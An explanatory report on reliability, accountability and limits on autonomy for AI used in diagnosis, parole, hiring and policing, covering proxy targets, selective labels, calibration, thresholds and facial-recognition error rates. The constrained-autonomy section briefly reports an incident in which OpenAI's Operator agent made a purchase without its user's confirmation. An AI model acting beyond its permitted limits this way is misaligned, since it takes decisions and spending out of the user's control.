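# Reliability, accountability and constrained autonomy in AI systems for high-stakes decisions

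## The three requirements and the four kinds of decision

AI systems for high-stakes decisions are programs that score, classify or recommend where a mistake can deprive someone of their health, liberty or livelihood. Hospitals use them to read scans, prison authorities to estimate who will reoffend, employers to sort applicants, and police forces to choose where to patrol. Three requirements recur in the standards and scholarship on such systems. Reliability means that the system should be right often enough where people use it. Accountability means that someone should have to explain and answer for what it does. Constrained autonomy means that it should decide alone only within limits people set beforehand. Almost any seller will promise all three, but it is much harder to state them in a form that an outsider can check before the system is used on a real case.

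### What each requirement means

Reliability is how consistently a system gives correct outputs for the people, place and period in which an organisation uses it. The international standard quoted by NIST, the US standards agency, in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines it similarly, as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given time and under given conditions. According to Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the users, inputs and conditions that the claim covers) and documented evidence. An accuracy figure such as 95% does not provide any of these by itself.

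A system can be unreliable even when it meets the requirements for accountability and constrained autonomy. Suppose a hospital buys software that may only mark mammograms for a radiologist to look at again, and names a department head who must answer for its use. The software stays within this limit but misses tumours, because the hospital's scanners differ from those that produced the training images.

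Accountability is a relationship between an identified actor, such as a public agency, and a forum, such as a court, an ombudsman or an audit body. The actor must give the forum information about a decision and then explain it. The forum can judge the decision and demand a remedy or impose a sanction. This definition comes from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, and *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) applies it to algorithms in government.

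Engineers often use "accountability" in a narrower sense. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) treats accountability and auditability as the mechanisms that let people reconstruct an action and assign it to an actor or a system component. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) likewise ask for actions that investigators can trace to their origin. A good log would meet that standard but could still leave a patient with nobody to complain to. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) reviews the work of the computer scientist Michael Winikoff, who lists a social framework for recourse, which a log does not provide, among the preconditions of trust in autonomous systems.

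A decision can violate accountability even if it is correct and the system has kept to its permitted tasks. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on diagnostic software in sub-Saharan Africa, argues that accountability stays with the clinician when a clinician reviews and endorses the output. If nobody does, accountability becomes "structurally unclear" and the patient has no recourse.

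Constrained autonomy means limits, set in advance, on which cases a system may decide and which actions it may take without a person's approval. Engineers of vehicles and robots call the permitted conditions an operational design domain. Farrell and colleagues regard such restrictions as often deliberate and appropriate because they make a system feasible to certify, but warn that a badly drawn limit can leave a system "safe only because it is no longer meaningfully autonomous". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an incident in which OpenAI's Operator, an agent that acts in a web browser, made a purchase without its user's confirmation. If the item had been exactly what the user wanted and OpenAI had been fully accountable for the purchase, the agent would have violated only this requirement, by acting outside its limits.

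### How the requirements depend on each other

Measured reliability limits how much autonomy a deployer can justify giving a system. When a system decides cases alone, nobody catches its errors, so a system with a 1% error rate that decides 20,000 cases a year leaves about 200 wrong decisions in place. The strength of the evidence for an error rate matters as much as the rate itself. If a system makes no errors on 300 representative cases, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 1%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 such cases without an error.

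A current example of the bargain is a pilot in Utah, where an AI agent processes prescription renewals for chronic conditions, across 192 drugs. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) uses the pilot to argue that the minimum safety conditions for autonomous prescribing are strict enough to remove much of what people ordinarily mean by "autonomy". Clinicians in its survey rejected autonomous prescribing by an uncalibrated system, one whose stated uncertainty did not match how often it was wrong. The restriction to renewals is itself a substantial limit, since a renewal continues a treatment the patient already has.

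The pattern of failures matters as well as their number. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running each task many times, taking the share of successful runs *p* for each task, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. For example, an agent that always completes eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two has a consistency of 1, while an agent that succeeds four times in five on every task has a consistency of 0.36, though both succeed in 80% of runs. A deployer can bar the first agent from the two tasks it fails, but cannot exclude the second agent's failures this way because they are spread across every task. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, so a higher benchmark score alone is a poor reason to widen a system's limits.

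Accountability supplies the evidence for both checks. An organisation that expects questions from a court or an auditor has a reason to record what the system recommended, what the staff did and what happened afterwards, and it can use the same records to work out error rates. Pan and colleagues point out that incident reports yield no rate unless someone has also counted the uses, and that old evidence may lose its validity when the model, its data or its tools change. Someone must therefore be responsible for counting uses and retesting the system. Accountability also depends on the system itself, because opaque models make it harder to trace causes and hold people to account for harm, as Habli (2025) observes in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*.

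### The chain from data to review

Decisions in all four fields follow the same steps. Data about a person or place go into a model, which produces a score. A threshold turns the score into a category, which carries a recommendation. A person decides, an action follows, and a later review may correct it. The model, its threshold, the people who use it and the rules on what follows from its output together make up the *decision system*. The organisation that builds or sells the system is its *provider*, and the one that makes decisions with it is its *deployer*. Testing the model alone is not enough, so *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, directs assessors to examine the whole application in its context of use.

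In 2024 a new Louisiana law removed the human decision from the chain for some prisoners seeking parole and let a score threshold decide instead. The state scores prisoners with a tool called TIGER, whose inputs include age at first arrest, work history, past crimes and earlier parole revocations. The parole board had previously weighed the score among other things. Under the new law, prisoners with a moderate or high score could no longer have a hearing, as ProPublica reported with Verite News in 2025. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prison population, had such scores, though not all of them were otherwise eligible for parole.

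Two prisoners with similar records and the same moderate TIGER score had different outcomes. At Alonzo Allen's hearing in 2021, a board member asked whether the score might be wrong. The warden spoke for Allen, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Almost four years later, he was working as a truck driver and had not violated parole. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, received a letter cancelling his hearing two months before it was due. He said officials had told him he could do nothing to change his score. Allen's case shows that a hearing could bring out what prisoners had done in prison to rehabilitate themselves, which TIGER scores did not include. His success does not prove TIGER inaccurate, since many people with a moderate score will not reoffend.

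The score rule's overall effect is harder to determine. In a later analysis, ProPublica counted 185 people paroled in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, compared with 858 in the previous two years. But the same law also required unanimous votes and a longer clean disciplinary record, and the board's director pointed to an earlier reform that had already released many eligible prisoners.

### What the systems do in the four fields

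In diagnosis, AI systems read images, sort patients by urgency and estimate future risk. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reported a December 2026 example, the ScreenTrustMRI trial, in which software identified women at high risk of breast cancer among those whose mammograms had looked clear. The women who then had an MRI scan had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times lower. This result came from combining the risk score with the scan, and the score alone would not have helped the women.

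Other trials change who reads the mammogram. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, software read the mammograms first. The physician Blackstone (2026) reports in *AI Reads First* that this approach found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no increase in false alarms. Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, describes a British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites that is now testing whether software can replace the second of two human readers.

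In personnel selection, software analyses application documents, ranks candidates or scores people already in the job. Busuioc cites school districts that used algorithms to evaluate teachers and to inform individual dismissals. Police forces use AI to forecast where crime will occur and to match faces. In 2020 Busuioc cited the Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System and at least 14 British forces that used or planned predictive tools. Some of these tools produce "heat maps" that commanders use to direct patrols.

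The stakes differ between the fields, and so does the time it takes for an error to come to light.

| | Who decides | Who bears the error | When it shows | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis** | Usually a clinician | The patient | False alarm: at the next test. Missed disease: months or years later | A false alarm mostly; lost treatment time often not |
| **Parole** | A board; in Louisiana, for many prisoners, the score and the statute | The prisoner, or the victim of a new crime | Wrong release: at a new offence. Wrong refusal: almost never | A board can still release, but cannot give back the time |
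| **Personnel selection** | A recruiter or manager | The applicant; also the employer | Poor hire: within months. Good applicant rejected: rarely | In principle, but the post is usually filled |
| **Policing** | Officers and commanders | The person stopped or arrested, or a victim left unprotected | Fruitless stop: at once. Misdirected patrols: perhaps never | Prosecutors can drop charges; nobody can undo the stop |

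Wrongful refusals in parole and hiring are hard to detect because nobody sees how the prisoner would have behaved outside or how the rejected applicant would have worked. A deployer who waits for complaints will therefore hear mostly about releases and hires that went badly. In policing, errors can look like successes. Busuioc describes a loop in which a model wrongly marks a district as high-crime, more officers go there and make more arrests, and those arrests become training data that appear to confirm the forecast.

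### Scoring tools, language models and agents

Three kinds of technology are used for this work, and they fail in different ways. A statistical scoring tool turns a fixed list of facts into a number. Louisiana State University (LSU), whose researchers helped build TIGER, describes using logistic regression, which weights each fact, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The same facts always give the same score, so a tester can compare a large batch of scores with the actual outcomes.

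A system built on a language model produces text, such as a summary of a patient's history or an assessment of a CV, and may give different answers to the same question. It can also reach a true conclusion through bad reasoning, which Pan and colleagues count as a failure. They count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a person.

Agents also take actions, such as calling other software, changing records or renewing a prescription. A tester then has to check what else the agent changed while reaching the right result, and whether it had permission to make those changes. Rabanser and colleagues keep such violations out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe among many harmless runs.

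### Counting the errors

For any system that sorts people into two groups, four numbers describe the results. Suppose a system examines 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have a disease:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System flags** | 40 (true positives) | 95 (false positives) | 135 |
| **System does not flag** | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
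| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

- *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the system flags: 40 / 50 = 80%.
- *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone: 855 / 950 = 90%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of non-cases that it flags: 95 / 950 = 10%, or 100% minus the specificity.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who really are cases: 40 / 135, or about 30%.

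The system classifies 895 of the 1,000 patients correctly, an accuracy of 89.5%. A system that never flagged anyone would score 95%, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a system detects a rare condition. A lower threshold would catch some of the ten missed patients but also cause more false alarms.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. If only 10 patients in 1,000 were ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 8 correct flags and 99 false ones, and the value would fall to about 7%. A value measured at one hospital therefore does not necessarily apply at another.

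Experts told ProPublica that a tool of this type may predict that 40 people out of 100 will reoffend without being able to tell which 40. If a state refuses parole to all 100, the positive predictive value is 40%, and 60 people who would not have reoffended stay in prison.

### The official names, and what they leave out

Official frameworks divide these requirements differently. NIST's framework, which is under revision, has the headings "valid and reliable" and "accountable and transparent", but none for limits on autonomy; it discusses human intervention under reliability and safety. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, are closer to the three requirements used here, with "technical robustness and safety", "accountability" and "human agency and oversight". Poretschkin and colleagues assess "reliability" and "autonomy and control"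 separately, and place system auditing under transparency.

All of these frameworks also list fairness and privacy as requirements, and a system can meet the other three without meeting these. For example, Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, objected that TIGER's use of work history "suggests that poor people should be less eligible for parole than wealthier people". Her objection would still apply if Louisiana published the tool's error rates, restored the board's hearings and made an official accountable for every score.

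## What the system is asked to predict

Sensitivity, specificity and other error rates compare a system's output with a recorded outcome, which is often not the outcome the decision is about. A parole board wants to know whether a prisoner will commit another crime, but it can give a developer only arrest records. Reoffending is the *target*, and rearrest is the *proxy* that the model predicts instead. A model can predict its proxy accurately and still be unreliable for its purpose. Ordinary testing will not reveal this, because it compares the model's predictions with the same proxy.

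### Health spending in place of medical need

US health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically put forward everyone who scored above the 97th percentile for this care. The extra care was meant for people with complex medical needs, but the score predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year.

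The score predicted spending about equally well for both groups, but it understated Black patients' need. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers such as transport and work, and to distrust and discrimination in the health system. The score did not use race as an input, but predicting spending was enough to reproduce this difference in costs.

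A count of diagnosed conditions is also a proxy for health, since people who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. The researchers therefore also compared blood pressure and laboratory results, and again found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

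The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome each model predicted. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black. When it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up, the share was 26.7%. The second model was somewhat worse at identifying high-cost patients, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

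Whether that loss matters depends on the health system's goal. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that the goal may have been to save money. In that case, spending would have been a suitable proxy, and critics should object to the goal rather than the proxy.

### Rearrest in place of reoffending

Suppose two groups of released prisoners reoffend at the same rate, but police patrol one group's neighbourhoods twice as heavily and so catch twice the share of its reoffenders.

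| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 300 (30%) | 300 (30%) |
| Share of reoffenders whom police arrest | 20% | 40% |
| People rearrested | 60 (6%) | 120 (12%) |

A model trained on these arrests scores people in group B as twice as risky as people in group A. It can do this without data on anyone's group, because postcode can serve as a proxy. Its scores of 6% and 12% are perfectly calibrated for rearrest, so a test on new arrest records would confirm them. If a parole board refused everyone who scored above 10%, it would keep all of group B in prison and release all of group A.

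Dividing the arrests by the arrest rate gives the true figure of 300 for both groups (60 / 0.2 and 120 / 0.4). *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) makes this correction for a Texas county, using arrest rates estimated from national surveys of crime victims and drug use. A developer who has only arrest records cannot make it. Past arrests mislead in the same way as inputs. If the arrest rates in the table applied to every offence, one earlier arrest would represent, on average, five offences in group A and two and a half in group B. A tester who compared people with equal arrest records would then be comparing people in group A with people in group B who had committed fewer offences, and the tool would look less biased than it is.

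Real arrest rates are harder to measure. Unequal enforcement is clearest for drug and traffic offences, because police find many of them by looking for them. For violent crime, *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the likelihood of arrest varies with the characteristics of the offence, including the offender's race. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) examined data on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in US courts, and estimated a gap of 12% to 19% in recorded reoffending between otherwise similar Black and White people. It treats this gap as a strong indication, but not proof, that biased arrests are the cause.

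### Ratings and past hires in place of job performance

Employers have no single record of how well someone does a job, so hiring tools predict other measures instead. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists sales figures for sales staff, whether flight attendants stay for a year, and client ratings for tutors. Sales figures leave out courtesy to customers and help given to colleagues, and students' ratings of their teachers are notoriously biased.

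Other tools learn from past hiring decisions and predict whom the recruiters would have chosen. High accuracy then means only that the software imitates the recruiters well. If the recruiters rejected people with career gaps, the software will too, and those rejections will count as correct predictions.

### Recorded crime and the feedback loop

A further problem for software that forecasts where crime will happen is the loop of patrols and arrests that Busuioc describes. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month, and each of the city's ten patrols discovers two. By chance, six patrols start in the north and four in the south, so the police record 12 offences in the north and 8 in the south. If commanders then divide the patrols in proportion to recorded crime, they will send six and four again every month and never discover that the districts have the same amount of crime. If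 they instead send all ten to the district with the higher forecast, they will record 20 offences in the north and none in the south.

Reports from the public weaken the loop. If residents of each district report another 30 offences a month, the first totals are 42 and 38. Proportional patrols then make the next totals 40.5 and 39.5, so the gap narrows. Sending every patrol to the higher district would still produce totals of 50 and 30. The danger depends on who supplies the records and how strongly commanders react to small differences.

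PredPol, renamed Geolitica in 2021, learned from crime reports. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018. Each prediction was for one type of crime in a box about 500 feet square during a police shift of more than 11 hours. Fewer than 100 predictions, under 0.5%, matched a reported crime. The match rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries. Plainfield suited the test because its police hardly used the software. When officers visit a box and no crime occurs, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the visit deterred a crime, so The Markup excluded the 129 predictions whose boxes officers had visited.

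The hit rate makes the software look worse than it was. The software issued 80 predictions a day in a town that recorded 336 crimes of the relevant types in almost ten months, or about one a day. Even one correct prediction for every crime would have given a hit rate of about 1.4%. The share of crimes that the software anticipated is more informative. It was 34 out of 336, or 10%, according to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), which rates the performance as slightly better than throwing darts at a map. A buyer should ask for a tougher comparison with a map of last year's incidents, which might do as well as the software because crime is so concentrated. In Seattle, half of the incidents reported over 14 years occurred on 4.5% of the blocks.

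The audit covers one town, which has little crime compared with the company's larger customers. Like the software, it measures success against reported crime. Victims reported less than half of violent and property crimes to US police in 2022, and an earlier federal study found Black, Latino and lower-income victims more likely to report than White and wealthier ones. Gizmodo's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* found that, across 38 jurisdictions, PredPol was more likely to predict crime in areas with fewer White residents. Differences in reporting may help to explain this pattern, but the pattern alone is not enough to separate differences in crime from differences in recording.

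Even a perfect forecast would not determine what the police should do. They might witness more crimes and make more arrests without preventing any crime. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people who worked on public-sector models in five countries. The researchers observe that a department that wants to treat all crime equally could mean two incompatible things: concentrating officers where they will make the most arrests, or giving a crime in a quiet area the same chance of a response as one in a busy area.

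### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even a perfect proxy is useful only in cases where someone has recorded it, and nobody can record how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, or how a rejected applicant would have done if accepted. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, where a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns from.

Suppose 200 defendants have identical files. A judge detains the 100 who seem agitated in court and releases the rest, and police later rearrest 10 of those released. A model trained on the records will give this kind of file a risk of 10%. The true figure for all 200 could be anywhere from 5%, if none of the detained defendants would have been rearrested, to 55%, if all of them would have been. Testing the model on records held back from training can't narrow this range, because those records also show outcomes only for people the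 judge released.

The same gap occurs in medicine when doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest from a patient they expect not to recover. Nobody then learns whether the patient would have recovered, so a fatal error can go unnoticed. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) compared models built using different, equally defensible ways of filling in these unknown outcomes. The models did about equally well on patients whose outcomes were known but gave drastically different predictions for the others.

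Treatment can also distort the outcomes that hospitals do record. Wang and colleagues describe a model that rated asthma patients as less likely to return to hospital. Doctors had been sending those patients to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk.

Collecting more data in the same way does not necessarily help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a decision-maker who retrains only on data from accepted people can end up arbitrarily far from the right model.

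### Partial remedies

One remedy is to let the people with known outcomes stand in for similar people without them. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, use this idea to estimate, before deployment, how a finished model will perform in a new place. At its core is an average, taken over everyone in the old records, of

*w* × (*D* / *π*) × *L*

Here *L* is the model's error on a person, and *D* is 1 if the outcome is known and 0 if it is not. *π* is the chance that a person with a given file has a known outcome, and *w* is how many times more common such files are in the new place than in the old. If judges released one in four people with a certain file, each released person counts as four, or as eight if such files are twice as common in the new place. On intensive-care records, the full method, which adds a statistical correction, came closer to the true error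 than methods that dealt with only the missing outcomes or only the change of population.

The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- Among people with the same recorded facts, those with known outcomes do not differ in risk from those without.
- The same file implies the same risk in both places.
- Every kind of person had some chance of a known outcome.
- The new place has no kinds of people who were missing from the old one.

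A tester can use the data to partly check whether every kind of person had a chance of a known outcome, but can't test the assumptions about equal risk this way. A judge who detains people because they seem agitated may already have violated one of those assumptions.

When the judge has acted on unrecorded information, an analyst may have to report a range instead of a single figure. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges for certain measures of error, and gives single figures only under assumptions much like those above. In the 200-defendant example, the range of 5% to 55% is too wide to justify any threshold.

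Analysts can narrow it by using something from outside the records. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) fills in the unseen outcomes with a second model's predictions, which helps only if that model is right about people unlike those it learned from. For cardiac arrest patients, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' opinions of what would have happened. Analysts can also compare lenient judges with strict ones, provided both receive similar cases. An employer can check more directly by hiring a few randomly chosen applicants from below the cut-off and seeing how they do, though a parole board could hardly do the same.

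### The case against predicting individuals

Wang and colleagues go further and argue against a whole class of systems. *Predictive optimisation*, as they call it, uses machine learning to predict a person's future and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. The class includes risk scores for bail and predictions of job success, but not PredPol, which makes predictions about places.

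Their argument starts from the developers' own justification, which is that such systems are accurate, fair and efficient. They raise seven objections to it:

- A good prediction may not identify a good action. A student may be likely to drop out because the family is moving, and tutoring will not change that.
- The proxy differs from the target.
- The people in the training data differ from those the system will judge.
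- Many social outcomes are hard to predict by any method.
- Error rates differ between groups in ways that adjusting the model cannot fully remove.
- Proper explanations and appeals use up the promised savings.
- People change their behaviour to suit the score, for example by filling a CV with keywords from the advertisement.

Wang and colleagues expect these problems to recur because they arise from steps that every developer of such a system must take. They examined eight widely used systems and found at least partial evidence of all seven problems in each. They conclude that people should presume such a system illegitimate until its developer and deployer have answered each objection. They apply a higher standard when a government uses the system, when the consequences are severe, and when the system imposes a burden such as detention instead of offering an opportunity.

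The 56 findings are weaker support than they appear. Wang and colleagues chose the eight systems for their importance, and their "partial" evidence includes findings about related systems and their own reasoning. All seven entries for Velogica, a life-insurance tool, are partial, though Wang and colleagues attribute some of the gaps to developers' secrecy. Finding a flaw also does not establish how large it is or that it cannot be fixed. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues nearly doubled the share of Black people in the highest-risk group by choosing a different proxy.

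The objection about actions is harder to answer. Wang and colleagues found no case among the systems they studied in which a forecast was enough to decide what to do. Defenders of prediction compare it to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where a forecast is enough because the umbrella works whenever it rains. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) suggests that cash grants to people likely to become homeless may fit this comparison, if the grants work for nearly everyone. It also cites a study of US unemployment services in which a claimant's predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped, so a better forecast would not have directed the services to the people who could benefit from them.

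### Would people do better?

Human decision-makers rely on the same proxies. Parole boards read arrest records and recruiters read past appraisals, and they weigh them differently from day to day. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is noisy, costly and often biased. A model at least has a written target that outsiders can dispute. In the hospital study, doctors who could consult patients' records as well as the scores enrolled a group that was 19.2% Black, while random selection at the same scores would have given 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness within each score band would have given 26.9%, so changing the proxy would have corrected far more of the bias than the doctors did.

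This reply shows that a bad proxy is not by itself a reason to prefer people, but it does not show that the model is better. Consistency helps when the rule is sound, but a consistent rule based on arrests would refuse every member of group B in the example above, whereas a board whose members disagreed would release some of them. People can also consider facts that the form has no field for. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* mentions an assessor who recorded that a disabled person had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee. The chapter adds that the model should seldom be compared with one person's hunch, since institutions make such decisions under rules, give reasons for them and allow appeals.

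Studies that compare judges with algorithms can also inadvertently favour the algorithm. If researchers score both by rearrest, a tool trained to predict rearrest has an advantage that may have nothing to do with crime. The case for replacing human judgment therefore needs evidence about what the algorithm predicts, and Wang and colleagues are right to ask the developer and deployer for it, at least where the decision can deprive someone of their liberty.

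### Checks before training

A deployer can settle much of this before anyone trains a model. Ziad Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that developers should carry out basic audits before a product "touches a real patient". Several checks on the target need only the existing records and some outside data:

1. Write down the goal, and the action that will follow from a high score, before looking at the data. Liu and colleagues recommend doing this with the people affected, because developers otherwise tend to predict whatever the database happens to contain. Ask for evidence that the action helps the people most likely to score highly.
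2. Trace how a true case enters the records. An offence becomes an arrest only if someone notices it, the police respond and they find the right person. Estimate the losses at each step for each group, using a source such as a victim survey that does not depend on the deployer's own decisions.
3. Rank the same people by several possible proxies. If the top group changes as much as it did in the hospital study, choosing between them is a policy decision, and a named official should make it and give reasons.
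4. Work out how unequal the recording would have to be to overturn the result. In the example of groups A and B, a twofold difference in arrest rates accounts for the entire gap in risk.
5. Count the missing outcomes for each kind of case. Where the organisation has never released or hired a certain kind of person, it has no evidence about them, and the system should not score them.
6. Mark which records came from the organisation's own activity. Plainfield's crime reports did not indicate whether a patrolling officer or a member of the public had reported the incident, so nobody could have used them to measure a feedback loop.

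If no available proxy passes, the deployer can use published eligibility rules or, for scarce places such as college admissions, a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Wang and colleagues propose both but consider lotteries unsuitable for decisions such as setting bail.

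## Error rates, calibration and differences between groups

Once a developer has chosen the outcome to predict, a tester can measure how well the scores match it. Scores can fail by not matching how often the outcome happens or, separately, by ranking people in the wrong order. Even if the scores pass both tests, the deployer still has to decide where to set the threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of error is.

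### Calibration

A score is calibrated if stated risks agree with observed frequencies: of people scored at 20%, about 20% have the outcome. To check this, testers sort people into bands by score and compare the average prediction in each band with what happened. Here is an invented example with 1,000 people:

| Predicted risk | People | Expected cases | Actual cases | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
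| 5% | 600 | 30 | 30 | 5% |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 45 | 15% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 30 | 30% |

A *calibration plot* shows predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed risk on the vertical axis. The points for a well-calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Here the second and third points fall below it, so the model overstates those risks. A common summary, the *expected calibration error*, averages the gaps, weighted by the number of people in each band: 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.5 percentage points. This average is small even though the error is 20 points for the people with the highest scores, whom a deployer is most likely to act on. A buyer should therefore ask for the plot as well as the average.

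Calibration alone is a weak requirement. A model that gave all 1,000 people the average risk of 10.5% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. Good overall calibration can also hide errors that cancel out. If 10% of one group and 30% of an equally large group have the outcome, a score of 20% for everyone is right on average but wrong for both groups. Testers therefore need to plot calibration separately for each group.

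### Ranking, and what AUC leaves out

The usual measure of ranking is the *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave AUC unchanged. AUC is the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. A deployer operates at one point on that curve, while AUC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, most of which no deployer would use.

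In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the Cognitec facial recognition software that British police use to search the Police National Database. Officers submit a picture of an unknown person, and the software looks for similar faces among stored custody photographs. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a test database of about 180,000 images and 3,914 searches for people who were not.

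| Match threshold | Correct finds per 1,000 searches for a person in the database | Wrong candidates per 1,000 searches for an absent person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 |

The area under a curve through these points is more than 0.99, which is an excellent score. At a threshold of 0.70, however, a third of the searches for people who are not in the database would give the police a wrong candidate. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but it would also return candidates for every person who was not in the database.

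### Setting the threshold

If the scores are calibrated, the threshold follows from the relative cost of the two errors. Let *p* be a person's risk, *C*<sub>FP</sub> the cost of flagging someone who is not a case, and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of missing someone who is. Flagging the person has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub>, and not flagging has an expected cost of *p* × *C*<sub>FN</sub>. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

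*p* > *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>)

A hospital that considers a missed cancer 19 times as bad as a needless recall should recall everyone whose risk of cancer exceeds 1 / 20, or 5%. The same rule can be used to work out how a decision weighs the two errors. In the example that experts gave ProPublica, 40 out of 100 prisoners with a certain score would reoffend. Refusing parole to all of them makes sense only if the state considers a wrongful release at least one and a half times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Officials may well believe that, but if they use this calculation they have to state the ratio, and a court or a legislature can then dispute it.

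The rule fails if the scores are wrong. In the calibration example, a deployer with a threshold of 40% would flag the 100 people scored at 50%, although their real risk was 30%.

### Why rare targets produce false alerts

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. Suppose 50,000 people pass, five of whom are on the watchlist, and the system detects 90% of listed people and gives one false alert for every 6,000 other faces. On average, it will produce 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 true alerts and 49,995 / 6,000 = 8.3 false ones. Only 35% of the alerts are correct, even though the system wrongly flags just 0.017% of the people who are not on the list. If 50 of the 50,000 people were on the watchlist instead of five, there would be 45 true alerts and still about 8.3 false ones, so 84% would be correct.

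The two error rates in this example are realistic. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the software on recordings of 401 volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff. At a threshold that some police deployments have used, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers. The laboratory expects one false alert per 5,700 faces with a watchlist of 18,000 people, and one per 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800, because each extra photograph is another chance of a false match. A police force can therefore cut false alerts by limiting its watchlist to people it urgently needs to find.

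The estimate of one in 5,700 is based on little data. The laboratory ran the test with 180,000 photographs and divided the result by ten. Three volunteers triggered all seven false alerts, and the group averages imply that one Black woman triggered five of them, on about half of her ten walks. The same few people who resemble someone on the list may therefore trigger false alerts repeatedly, and an average per face does not show this.

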